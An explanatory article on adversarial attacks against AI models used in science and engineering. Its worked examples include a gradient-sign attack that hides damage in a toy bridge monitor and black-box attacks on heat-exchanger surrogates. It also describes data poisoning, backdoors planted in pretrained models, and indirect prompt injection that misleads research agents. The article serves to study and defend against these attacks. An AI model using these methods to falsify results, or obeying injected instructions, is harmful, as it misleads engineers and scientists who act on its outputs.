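# Adversarial attacks on AI models in science and engineering, and the harm that wrong results can do

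## AI models in science and engineering, and where they can be attacked

An adversarial attack on an AI model is a deliberate change to the model's inputs, or to the data and code behind it, that makes the model return a wrong result. Much of the early research concerned spam filters and image classifiers. Scientists and engineers now use related models to predict how ice and air flow, read sensors on structures, forecast the weather and search public data for answers. A wrong number, map or paragraph from one of these models usually looks like any other, and somebody may act on it.

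### Four uses

Engineers and scientists usually simulate a flow of air, water or ice with a solver, a conventional program that computes the answer from the governing equations. One run can take a long time, and engineers usually need many, sometimes thousands, to compare designs or to see how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. So they train a surrogate model, a fast learned model that approximates the solver. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as its example, since ice behaves as a slow fluid over the years. The surrogate takes the ice's thickness and its friction against the ground as inputs and returns the glacier's velocity. A surrogate like this one, which maps a whole input function to a whole solution field, is a neural operator. Researchers can run it under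 many plausible friction patterns to work out how the glacier might affect sea level. The paper describes a field that has developed faster than its standards for checking and reporting. It is much harder to establish how many firms approve designs based on a surrogate's results in 2026.

A bridge vibrates under traffic and wind, and a loss of stiffness shifts the frequencies at which it vibrates. Engineers can infer damage from measurements of this vibration, a practice called structural health monitoring. A classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, can use a short stretch of readings from accelerometers on the deck to label the bridge "sound" or "damaged". Many large bridges already have these sensors. Learned classifiers still seem to be used mostly in research, and there is little public evidence that bridge owners rely on them to decide whether to close a bridge.

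Weather forecasting is the furthest along in using AI models. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs an AI forecasting model in live operation to supplement its physics-based models. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that it produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model needs. The intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also runs an AI model beside its physics model. An upgrade that ECMWF announced in May 2026 gives the AI model its first data-driven forecasts of waves and snow cover, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026). But ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes the centre's machine-learned forecasts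 up to six weeks ahead as experimental.

The newest of the four is the research agent, a language model with tools that searches sources, runs analyses and writes up conclusions. A hydrologist might ask one whether the spring floods on a certain river come earlier than they did in 1980. The agent downloads gauge records from a public site, writes and runs a statistical analysis, and returns a two-page report with a chart. Data providers have begun to cater for agents. For example, ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) explores add-on skills that help agents find and access its weather data. This is a sign of interest, but it doesn't show how much research already depends on agents.

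### How a gradient finds the weak spot

Each of these models has parameters, numbers that determine its output for a given input. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's outputs with known answers, measures the mismatch as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In the glacier example, the known answers are velocities from a solver, and the loss is the average squared difference between them and the model's outputs. During inference, which follows training, the parameters stay fixed and the model turns new inputs into outputs.

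Using a surrogate often involves estimating unknown inputs. Nobody knows the friction under the Humboldt Glacier, so researchers look for the friction pattern that makes the predicted velocities match recent measurements. Jakeman and colleagues point out that this optimisation adjusts the model's inputs and keeps its parameters fixed. An attack on a model can use much the same calculation with a different aim. In the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2019), Nicolas Papernot, then a research scientist at Google Brain, explains that training uses the derivatives of the error with respect to the parameters, while an attacker uses the derivatives with respect to the input. The derivatives for all the inputs form the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error, or any other output of interest, changes as each input increases slightly.

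A deliberately tiny damage monitor makes this concrete. It reads two numbers, a and b, each a measured shift in one of a bridge's vibration frequencies on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

score = 4a − 2b

A score above 1 means "damaged". On a damaged bridge the readings are a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, so the score is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 and the alarm goes off. The gradient of the score is the pair (4, −2). Now suppose an attacker can shift each reading by at most 0.05. The shift is the perturbation and the limit on it is the perturbation budget. There are four ways to spend the whole budget:

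| Change to a | Change to b | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.3 | damaged |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 1.5 | damaged |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 1.1 | damaged |
| −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.9 | sound |

Only the last one hides the damage, and the attacker can find it without trying the others. The signs of the gradient are enough: lower the input with the positive weight, raise the input with the negative one. The score drops by 0.05 × (4 + 2) = 0.3. (The bridge is as damaged as before, so "sound" is plainly wrong here; with a surrogate, a changed input can change the true answer too, which makes error harder to define.)

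Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a linear model has n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who can move each input by ε can move the output by εmn. In the two-input example, that is 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.3. With 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 3, moving each input by only 0.0001 has the same effect. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out and would typically move the output by about 0.01, so a test with noisy inputs can miss the weakness altogether. Zhang and Li (2022) found this in *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training* for surrogates of a bending plate with 4,096 inputs.

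Neural networks are not linear, but over a small neighbourhood a straight-line approximation is often good enough to attack them. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every input by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J the loss, θ the parameters, x the input and y the correct answer. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this method on images of handwritten digits, one network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The allowed change was large, a quarter of each pixel's full range, but the network's high confidence still gave no warning of the errors.

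In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that barely perceptible changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". Many of the same images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Researchers still debate why this happens. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, while others attribute it to networks' reliance on features that mean nothing to the human eye. Theoretical work continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

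An attacker needs the model itself to compute a gradient directly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, and has to search by making small changes. If raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.04, for example, the attacker learns that a has a weight of 4. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the altered input on the real target. Gray-box attacks lie in between, as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, report that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. They consider the assumptions behind white-box attacks very strong, and such attacks useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. For a bridge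 monitor or a national weather service, the harder part may well be gaining access to the inputs.

### From sensor to decision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), whose current edition Vassilev and colleagues completed in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include blocking access to a system, extracting private information from it, and forcing it to produce outputs that suit the attacker. NIST calls the last of these an integrity violation, and wrong scientific results mostly fall into this category.

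The attacks that matter most here are evasion, data poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection. They enter at different points between a measurement and the decision based on it.

| Sensor → | Data store → | Model → | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometers, satellites, weather stations | Training archives, public datasets, papers, web pages | Trained parameters, or a language model with tools | Close the bridge, issue the warning, approve the design, publish the finding |
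| Evasion: altered readings at the time of use | Data poisoning before training; false data or prompt injection in what an agent retrieves | Backdoor: a planted flaw that only a trigger sets off | The wrong result takes effect |

The attack on the toy bridge monitor is an example of evasion, in which an attacker changes the output of a deployed model by altering its input. An input that the attacker has altered within a stated budget is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues discuss evasion almost entirely in terms of classifiers and their labels, but their glossary defines an adversarial example more broadly, as an input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior". The broader definition fits surrogates and weather models, which return fields of numbers rather than labels.

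An attacker can also alter a physical object, so that the data are already adversarial when a sensor records them. At the same National Academies workshop, Bo Li of the University of Illinois showed stop signs with stickers on them that an object detector classified as speed-limit signs. Attackers do not always use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues cite an analysis of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, which people had evaded by cropping, masking or blurring their images. A surrogate may take its inputs from a design file instead of a sensor, and an attacker would then alter that file. It may also receive inputs through a digital twin, a model of a particular physical system that its operators keep up to date with sensor readings.

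In weather forecasting, data assimilation combines observations from satellites, stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Operational AI models still start from an estimate that this conventional method produces, according to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*. An attacker therefore has to get a falsified observation through assimilation before it reaches the AI model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a newer system, now being brought into real-time use, that forecasts directly from observations without assimilation.

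In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes some of the examples a model learns from, and the resulting fault remains when the model is used. NIST describes a case involving industrial plants, whose operators often retrain their attack detectors on fresh sensor data because normal readings drift as a plant ages. An attacker who feeds in signals from a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that a later attack goes unnoticed. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an attack on availability, although its effect is that the detector wrongly indicates that the plant is not under attack.

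ECMWF and several national weather services maintain a common catalogue of training datasets, which ECMWF's *Anemoi* describes as drawing on past analyses, satellite and ground observations, and contributions from national services. Sharing a catalogue makes it easier to trace where data came from, but an error in it, deliberate or otherwise, could reach more than one model.

A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants during training to make the model fail only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so it will probably pass a standard accuracy test. Planting a backdoor through the data is hard because the attacker has to corrupt the training set and later put the trigger into a live input. An easier method is to plant it in a pretrained model, which many developers use as a starting point. Vassilev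 and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived further training by the downstream user.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, including those that run research agents. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as text in a single channel, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a web page or a paper, and a model that reads the document may follow it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the model directly and the user is often the victim. Researchers have used it to make systems summarise sources incorrectly and suppress some sources altogether.

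A table of false river levels can mislead an agent as effectively as planted instructions can. This attack could be called indirect data poisoning, since ordinary data poisoning corrupts the data a model trains on, and the agent's model never trains on the table. NIST lists the closest attack in its taxonomy, planting false documents in a database that a language model consults, under indirect prompt injection.

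An attacker who has broken into the right computer could overwrite a model's output without attacking the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to conventional cybersecurity, but some attacks on models probably require an intrusion too, such as tampering with a private sensor feed or training archive. Public data can be much easier to tamper with. Some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content.

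## What counts as a wrong result

If an attacker slightly changes every pixel in a photograph of a bus, the photograph still shows a bus, so a classifier that labels it "ostrich" is wrong. Szegedy and colleagues relied on this in 2013 when they wrote that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image", in a passage that *Adversarial Gain* (2018) reprints in its collection of definitions. Researchers in medical imaging still use much the same condition. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which studies a network that helps to choose settings for CT scans, requires that the perturbation leave the content of the image unchanged.

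Changing a physical input can change the correct answer. If an attacker raises the heat flowing into a simulated cooling channel, the water should get hotter, and a surrogate model that predicts hotter water is right. A tester who checked only whether the output had changed would record a successful attack on an accurate model.

### Which answer to compare with

Even researchers who work on image classifiers have not agreed on what "adversarial example" means. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term and prefers to define it broadly, as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Under this definition, the change to the input can be large, the attack can fail, and human perception does not determine the correct output. The last point suits engineering well, because people cannot tell a column's buckling load by looking at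 it.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the competing definitions by whether they compare the model's output on the altered input with its output on the original input, the true answer for the original input, or the true answer for the altered input. The definitions all agree if the model is right about the original input and small changes never alter the true answer. To see how much the definitions can differ, Diochnos and colleagues study rules of the form "yes, if every item on this list is present". Removing one listed item changes the correct answer from yes to no. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly changes its answer too, and a definition that compares the model's two outputs counts that change as a successful attack. Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the output with the true answer for the altered input.

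For most data, the true answer for an altered input is hard to get. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls error relative to that answer "typically not measurable", because altered inputs usually come without labels, and uses the true answer for the original input instead. For models that predict numbers, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) assumes that the model's output is close to the truth, since the truth is generally unknown.

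A solver removes this difficulty, because it can compute a fresh answer for any altered input. Sun (2025, revised 2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, compares three measures for a surrogate F, a solver G, an original input x and a perturbation d:

- the prediction change, |F(x+d) − F(x)|
- the error against the old answer, |F(x+d) − G(x)|
- the error against the new answer, |F(x+d) − G(x+d)|

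(When the output is a whole field, such as a map of velocities, the bars stand for the overall size of the difference between two fields.)

Suppose the surrogate is perfect, so that F and G always agree. The error against the new answer is then zero whatever the attacker does. The other two measures both equal |G(x+d) − G(x)|, the real physical effect of the change, so they can be large even though the model has made no error. Only the error against the new answer isolates the model's error.

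### A column that buckles

Take a steel column with pinned ends, which can turn but cannot move sideways. In Euler's formula, it buckles under a load of

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the length. With E = 210 GPa, I = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴ and L = 4.00 m, the buckling load is about 1,295 kN. An imaginary surrogate predicts 1,310 kN, which is about 1% too high. An attacker then changes the recorded length to 4.04 m. Longer columns buckle under smaller loads, so the correct answer falls to about 1,270 kN, but the surrogate now returns 1,900 kN.

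The prediction change is 590 kN, the error against the old answer is 605 kN and the error against the new answer is 630 kN. All three measures expose this surrogate, and the choice between them hardly seems to matter. It matters more for a perfect surrogate, and for one that ignores the change in length altogether:

| Surrogate | Prediction at 4.00 m | Prediction at 4.04 m | Prediction change | Error against old answer | Error against new answer |
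|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 1,310 | 1,900 | 590 | 605 | 630 |
| Perfect | 1,295 | 1,270 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Unresponsive | 1,310 | 1,310 | 0 | 15 | 40 |

All values are in kN. The unresponsive surrogate is the most robust of the three when measured by prediction change. It also has a smaller error than the perfect surrogate when measured against the old answer. Only the error against the new answer ranks the surrogates correctly.

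The gap widens with the size of the change. If the attacker can shorten the recorded length to 3.50 m, the correct load rises to about 1,692 kN, and a perfect surrogate's prediction changes by nearly 400 kN. An attacker who searches for the largest prediction change may therefore just find the inputs that affect real columns most. Sun found that attacks aimed at the error against the new answer usually produced larger such errors than attacks aimed at the other two measures.

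### As sensitive as the physics

For a small change d, the surrogate's error e = F − G changes approximately as

e(x+d) ≈ e(x) + d · (F′(x) − G′(x))

where F′ and G′ are the slopes of the surrogate and the solver, the rates at which their outputs change with the input. The error grows only if the slopes differ. For the 4 m column, the true slope is −2P/L, or about 6.5 kN less load for each extra centimetre. A surrogate with the same slope stays 15 kN too high as the length changes. The unresponsive surrogate, whose slope is zero, gets worse by 6.5 kN with every centimetre.

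A good surrogate should therefore be as sensitive as the physics, so robustness means something different here than it does for an image classifier. Sun makes the same argument for whole fields, where there is a slope for each pair of input and output instead of a single slope. Sun argues that a neural operator's slopes should match the solver's, which may be large, and objects to some earlier work that judged the operator's stability by the size of its own slopes and treated smaller ones as safer.

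Sun also separates a surrogate's error on the original input from the growth of that error under attack. The fragile surrogate was already off by 15 kN on the original record, so the attack accounts for 615 of the 630 kN. When a surrogate is already inaccurate, its error against the new answer may be large even if the attack added little.

How a study measures error affects how its results should be read. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked surrogates of a heat exchanger and scored each attack by the change in the prediction, divided by the size of the original prediction. They describe the error as rising from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. But the 1.5% is how far the surrogate's predictions were from the solver's answers on test data, while the larger figures are how far its predictions moved from its own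 earlier output. Part of that change may be correct, because the altered input describes different physical conditions. In a fast channel flow, the pressure drop rises roughly with the square of the velocity. The study's limits allow an attacker to raise a recorded inlet velocity from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, which would increase the true pressure drop by about 40%. Separating the surrogate's error from the correct change requires running the solver on the altered input.

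Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues also offer a proof that a surrogate with accurate values and slopes must inherit the sensitivity of the physics, and they conclude that its vulnerability is intrinsic. That conclusion depends on how error is measured. If error is measured against the correct answer for the altered input, a surrogate should have this sensitivity. The sensitivity is still dangerous if the altered reading is false, because an accurate model will carry the false reading through to its output.

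In a later paper, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, three of the same researchers (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) switch to measuring the surrogate's error against the new answer, which they get by running the solver on each attacked input. They also train the surrogate on these new answers, which teaches it to "track the physics". Conventional adversarial training instead pairs the attacked input with the original answer, which teaches a model to keep its prediction steady.

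Solver runs take a lot of computation, so some researchers instead check whether the surrogate's output satisfies the governing equations. Sun considers this a weaker test because a wrong solution may also pass it, especially when a flow evolves over time and the surrogate returns only its final state. For proteins there is usually no solver to run, so researchers often have to measure how far a predicted structure has moved from the original prediction.

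### When the record is false

So far, the column's recorded length has matched its real length. Now suppose the attacker changes the recorded length to 4.04 m while the real column is still 4.00 m long. A perfect surrogate returns 1,270 kN, which is correct for a 4.04 m column, but the column on site will carry 1,295 kN.

Here the false answer errs on the safe side by 25 kN, but it could as easily err on the unsafe side. If the real column is 5.00 m long and the record gives 4.00 m, a perfect surrogate returns 1,295 kN for a column that buckles at about 829 kN. An engineer who puts 1,000 kN on it expects a safe margin, and the column fails. The solver would have given the same wrong answer. This is input falsification, in which the calculation is correct for the column in the record but not for the real one. Model fragility is the opposite fault, in which the input may be true and the model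 still returns 1,900 kN.

An attack can involve both, and simple arithmetic separates them:

F(x+d) − G(x) = [F(x+d) − G(x+d)] + [G(x+d) − G(x)]

For the fragile surrogate and a column that is really 4.00 m long, this is 605 = 630 − 25, where 630 is the model's error and −25 is the effect of the false record. The error against the old answer, 605, is the total error for anyone who relies on the result. It therefore measures the harm to a decision when the real object has not changed, although it cannot show whether the model or the false record caused that harm. Diochnos and colleagues describe a similar situation for classifiers, where the aim is to recover the true label of an original from a corrupted copy.

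The user needs either the old or the new answer, depending on what happens to the altered number. If an attacker edits a design file and the fabricator cuts the column to the edited length, the column really has that length, so the user needs the new answer. A false temperature reading from a reactor does not change the reactor's actual temperature, so its operators need the old answer. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues assume an attacker of the second kind, who corrupts sensor readings before they reach a digital twin. A full account of such an attack needs two solver runs, one on the true readings and one on the false ones.

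The distinction also affects which check can expose the fault. Running the solver on the recorded length of 4.04 m reveals the fragile surrogate at once, but somebody has to measure the column to detect a false record.

### How small is a small change

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in several ways, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another. For example, adding 4 cm to a 4 m column changes its length by only 1%, but a fabricator with a steel tape can measure the column to within a few millimetres and would notice the extra 4 cm immediately.

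Sun limits most attacks by a norm, a single number for the size of the whole change. The norm might be the largest change to any one value, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, or the number of values changed. Norms are convenient for comparing attacks on one model, but a limit is hard to interpret without knowing how the norm is calculated. For example, suppose an input has 1,024 grid points, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 allows a change of only about 0.03 at every point if the norm sums the squares, but a change across the full scale if it averages them. Inputs in different units, such as metres per second and watts per square metre, must be rescaled before a norm can combine them, and the choice of scale determines which changes count as small.

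Setting the perturbation budget by instrument noise ties it to what an operator could notice. A shift smaller than the usual scatter of a sensor's readings will not stand out in any single reading, but it may stand out in an average. If single readings scatter by 2 mm, the average of 100 independent readings scatters by only 0.2 mm, so a constant false shift of 1 mm becomes visible. Weather centres already have a similar measure in their ensembles, which are sets of parallel forecasts started from slightly different states of the atmosphere, partly to represent errors in the observations. Forecasters already treat a perturbation as possible if it stays within the spread of those starting states.

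Physical limits require that an altered value could really occur. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues let the attacker replace up to ten of 102 inputs, but each new value must stay within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. For the inlet velocity, this means 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, which is inside the design range of 4.0 to 5.0. These limits keep each value plausible but still allow large changes. Moving from 4.0 to 4.77, for example, is a change of about three standard deviations. Values that are plausible separately can also be implausible together. In the training data, the heat along the channel wall always follows half of a sine wave. An attack that replaces one point leaves a kink that no training example has, even though every value passes a range check. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checks for individually plausible inputs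 that are inconsistent with each other.

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam's attacker adds a smooth bump to the starting profile of a simple flow, and the largest bump is 30% to 60% of the profile's typical peak. They reason that the true solution changes only slightly, because the equation's solutions depend continuously on the starting state. But continuity only guarantees that the effect shrinks to zero as the bump does, not that a bump half as high as the signal has a slight effect. Their measure is still sound, because they run the solver on the altered profile and so don't need the true solution to stay the same.

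### Hard cases

In a chaotic system, the solver's answer can depend on differences too small for anyone to measure. If a difference of 0.01 °C doubled every day, it would exceed 10 °C after ten days. Two runs of the same solver would then disagree badly, and a surrogate's distance from either run would show little about its quality. The error against the new answer is useful for early lead times, before small differences have grown large. Later, comparing the range of outcomes in two ensembles makes more sense than comparing two single forecasts.

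Weather models also complicate the rule that a surrogate should be as sensitive as the physics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) applied tiny perturbations to AI and physics-based models. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but much more slowly in the AI models. They then ran the four published versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, which step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 1-hour version came closest to the rapid growth in the physics-based models, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

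Their explanation is that the training data leave out small, fast motions, so the AI models learn the average effect of these motions but not how the motions amplify errors. They tested this on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on the complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than those trained on coarse data.

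Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked at four newer AI models that produce their own ensembles. They conclude that these models, too, struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. The evidence is more limited than for the older models because it covers forecasts from only one date, in June 2021. At scales of about 400 km, three of the four models also started with as much spread as the physics-based ensemble ever reached, so there was little growth to reproduce. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth of that spread and did not catch up.

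An AI weather model can therefore be less sensitive than the solver and still forecast the real atmosphere better. Euler's formula was assumed to be true for the column, but a weather solver is itself an approximation, and forecasts are ultimately judged against the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a numerical model does not by itself make an AI model wrong. Requiring an AI model to match the solver's slopes is sensible where the solver is trustworthy and the system is not chaotic, as with the column or steady heat flow.

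A model can also give a wrong result without being attacked, because the input is unlike its training data. For example, a surrogate trained on columns of 3 to 6 m may give an answer for a 12 m column that is far from the correct one. If an attacker chose the 12 m column because the model fails there, it would count as an adversarial example under Goodfellow's definition, but not under one that requires a small change to the input.

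Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to errors. Earlier studies found that AI weather models did worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for record heat over land when the AI models forecast a range of outcomes. *Beyond the record* (2026) finds the same for most of the variables and lead times it examined. This may be because a local record is not necessarily new to a global model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can learn from similar events in other regions.

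Whether AI or physics-based models forecast extreme weather better depends partly on what counts as an error. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 42 °C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 36 °C. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is 36.6 °C, which will be far too low whenever the temperature reaches 42 °C. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), physics-based models usually do better if a test considers only the days on which an extreme occurred, while AI models generally do better if false alarms are penalized more than misses. Anyone testing an attack on a forecast also has to choose the measure of error beforehand, because otherwise almost any shift in the forecast could count as damage.

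A sensor fault can produce exactly the same false number as an attacker. If a gauge drifts and reports 4.04 m for a 4.00 m column, every quantity in the example stays the same, including the 605 kN error. The data don't show intent, but intent affects how likely the worst case is, because an attacker, unlike a fault, looks for the most damaging change. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues found that random changes within the same limits rarely had such large effects. Frequent large errors from ordinary faults would therefore suggest that a model, or the physics, is sensitive in many directions.

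A correct analysis of fabricated data can still give a wrong result. Suppose someone invents forty years of river levels with a trend towards earlier floods, and a research agent fits the trend correctly. Rerunning the statistics gives the same trend, so comparing the two results shows no error, but the conclusion about the river is still false. Input falsification is the only fault here, so a more capable model would reach the same conclusion unless it questioned where the levels came from.

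Finally, an attacker can leave the inputs alone and alter the solver. If the altered solver multiplies every buckling load by 1.3, the 4 m column comes out at 1,684 kN. There is no perturbation d to measure. A surrogate trained on the altered solver's answers would learn the same mistake, so its error against the new answer would be close to zero. To find the fault, an engineer needs an untouched program, a hand calculation or a test on a real column. The fast16 malware, which tampered with conventional calculation software, belongs to this category. An engineer who received its results would have faced the same problem, although it was not an adversarial attack on an AI model.

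## Attacks on models that stand in for simulations

Each of Roy and colleagues' simulations of flow through a heat exchanger took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, while their surrogates produce a result in about two milliseconds. A surrogate gets this speed by compressing the problem into a short list of internal numbers. Altering one input can change those numbers and therefore the entire predicted field.

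### How one input reaches the whole field

A DeepONet, one of the most common designs for a neural operator, consists of two networks. The branch network reads the input function, such as the heating at 100 points along a wall, and turns it into internal numbers b₁, b₂ and so on, often 256 of them. The trunk network reads a position y and returns equally many numbers for that position. The prediction is the sum of their products plus a constant:

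prediction at y = b₁t₁(y) + b₂t₂(y) + … + bₚtₚ(y) + c

Each t is a fixed pattern over the whole channel, and the inputs determine only how much each pattern contributes.

For a channel with five points, a model might add two patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), each multiplied by an internal number. If those numbers are 2 and 0.5, and the constant is left out, the predicted field is 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0. If a false reading from one heat sensor raises the first number to 3, every value in the field rises by 1, however far it is from the sensor. In a solver, extra heat has to spread from cell to cell according to the equations, and its effect often fades with distance. The model's sum doesn't include the sensor's position, so the model can learn this behavior only from the training data.

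### A heat exchanger with 102 inputs

Roy and colleagues' benchmark is fluid flow through a rectangular channel with a heated wall. The inputs are the velocity and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heating at 100 points along the wall. The outputs are the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 mesh points, or 15,908 numbers. The team ran 1,546 simulations, trained on 1,236 of them and kept 310 for testing.

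They compared four designs. S-DeepONet reads the heating values in order with a recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each step. POD-DeepONet builds each output field from 32 patterns extracted from the training simulations. NOMAD and MIMONet both pass the branch and trunk numbers through another network, but NOMAD first multiplies the numbers together, while MIMONet first joins the lists end to end. All four designs had average errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on the test cases.

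The attack is black-box and uses differential evolution, a search that starts with random candidate changes, recombines the better ones and keeps whatever moves the prediction furthest. The team attacked every test case on every model, altering up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs, for a total of 4,960 attacks. Each search could run the surrogate roughly 6,000 times for a one-input attack and 60,000 times for a ten-input attack, which takes between 30 seconds and five minutes on a fast graphics processor. But each attack is tailored to one case, so a real attacker would need a copy of the model, or unnoticed access to it, and would need to know the other readings at the time.

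An attack counts as a success if the change in the prediction, relative to its original size, exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 10%, every attack succeeded except 13% of the one-input attacks on NOMAD. The success rates at higher thresholds, in percent, were:

| Threshold | Model | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | MIMONet | 55.8 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 91.7 |
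| 20% | NOMAD | 54.2 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 20% | S-DeepONet | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | POD-DeepONet | 71.3 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| 30% | MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| 30% | NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| 30% | S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| 40% | MIMONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | NOMAD | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| 40% | S-DeepONet | 0 | 77.7 | 93.5 | 99.0 |
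| 40% | POD-DeepONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract makes the attacks look more severe, reporting errors of 37% to 63% from changes to fewer than 1% of the inputs. With 102 inputs, only a one-input attack stays below 1%, and no such attack moved any prediction by more than 40%. The abstract's range comes from the worst case for each model across all budgets: 37.0% for POD-DeepONet, 38.3% for MIMONet, 47.7% for NOMAD and 62.8% for S-DeepONet. According to the table, NOMAD's worst case needed at least five altered inputs and S-DeepONet's at least three. The average successful attack moved the prediction by 24% to 28% on three of the models and by 42% on S-DeepONet.

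As a control, the team altered randomly chosen inputs within the same limits, 50 times for each test case. With three inputs on S-DeepONet, random changes succeeded 1.0% of the time at the 30% threshold, compared with 94.5% for the search. The highest success rate for random changes, across all models and budgets, was 8.7%. A perfect surrogate could produce the same contrast, so it doesn't show that the models are wrong. If the flow depends mainly on the inlet velocity, a random pick from 102 inputs will usually miss that input, while a search will find it.

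White-box access would not always have helped the attacker. Roy and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient while staying within the budget. On POD-DeepONet, it succeeded in at most 6% of cases at the 30% threshold, while differential evolution reached 34%. On NOMAD with ten inputs, the gradient method did better, succeeding in 82% of cases compared with 66% for differential evolution. An engineer who tests a surrogate only with gradient attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that it is robust.

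### How much of the change was error

Roy and colleagues report no solver runs on the altered inputs, so their success rates count correct changes in the model's output as well as errors. Other details in the study still give a fair idea of which changes were errors.

Every successful one-input attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature, not the heating. The limits keep both values within the design range, so the altered input is an ordinary operating condition, and the models are usually accurate to within 2% on such conditions. The training simulations also cover these conditions densely, because the simulations differ in only three numbers: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the peak of the heating profile. Most of the change in the predictions was therefore probably correct for the altered input, and the harm from such an attack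 would come from the false inlet reading.

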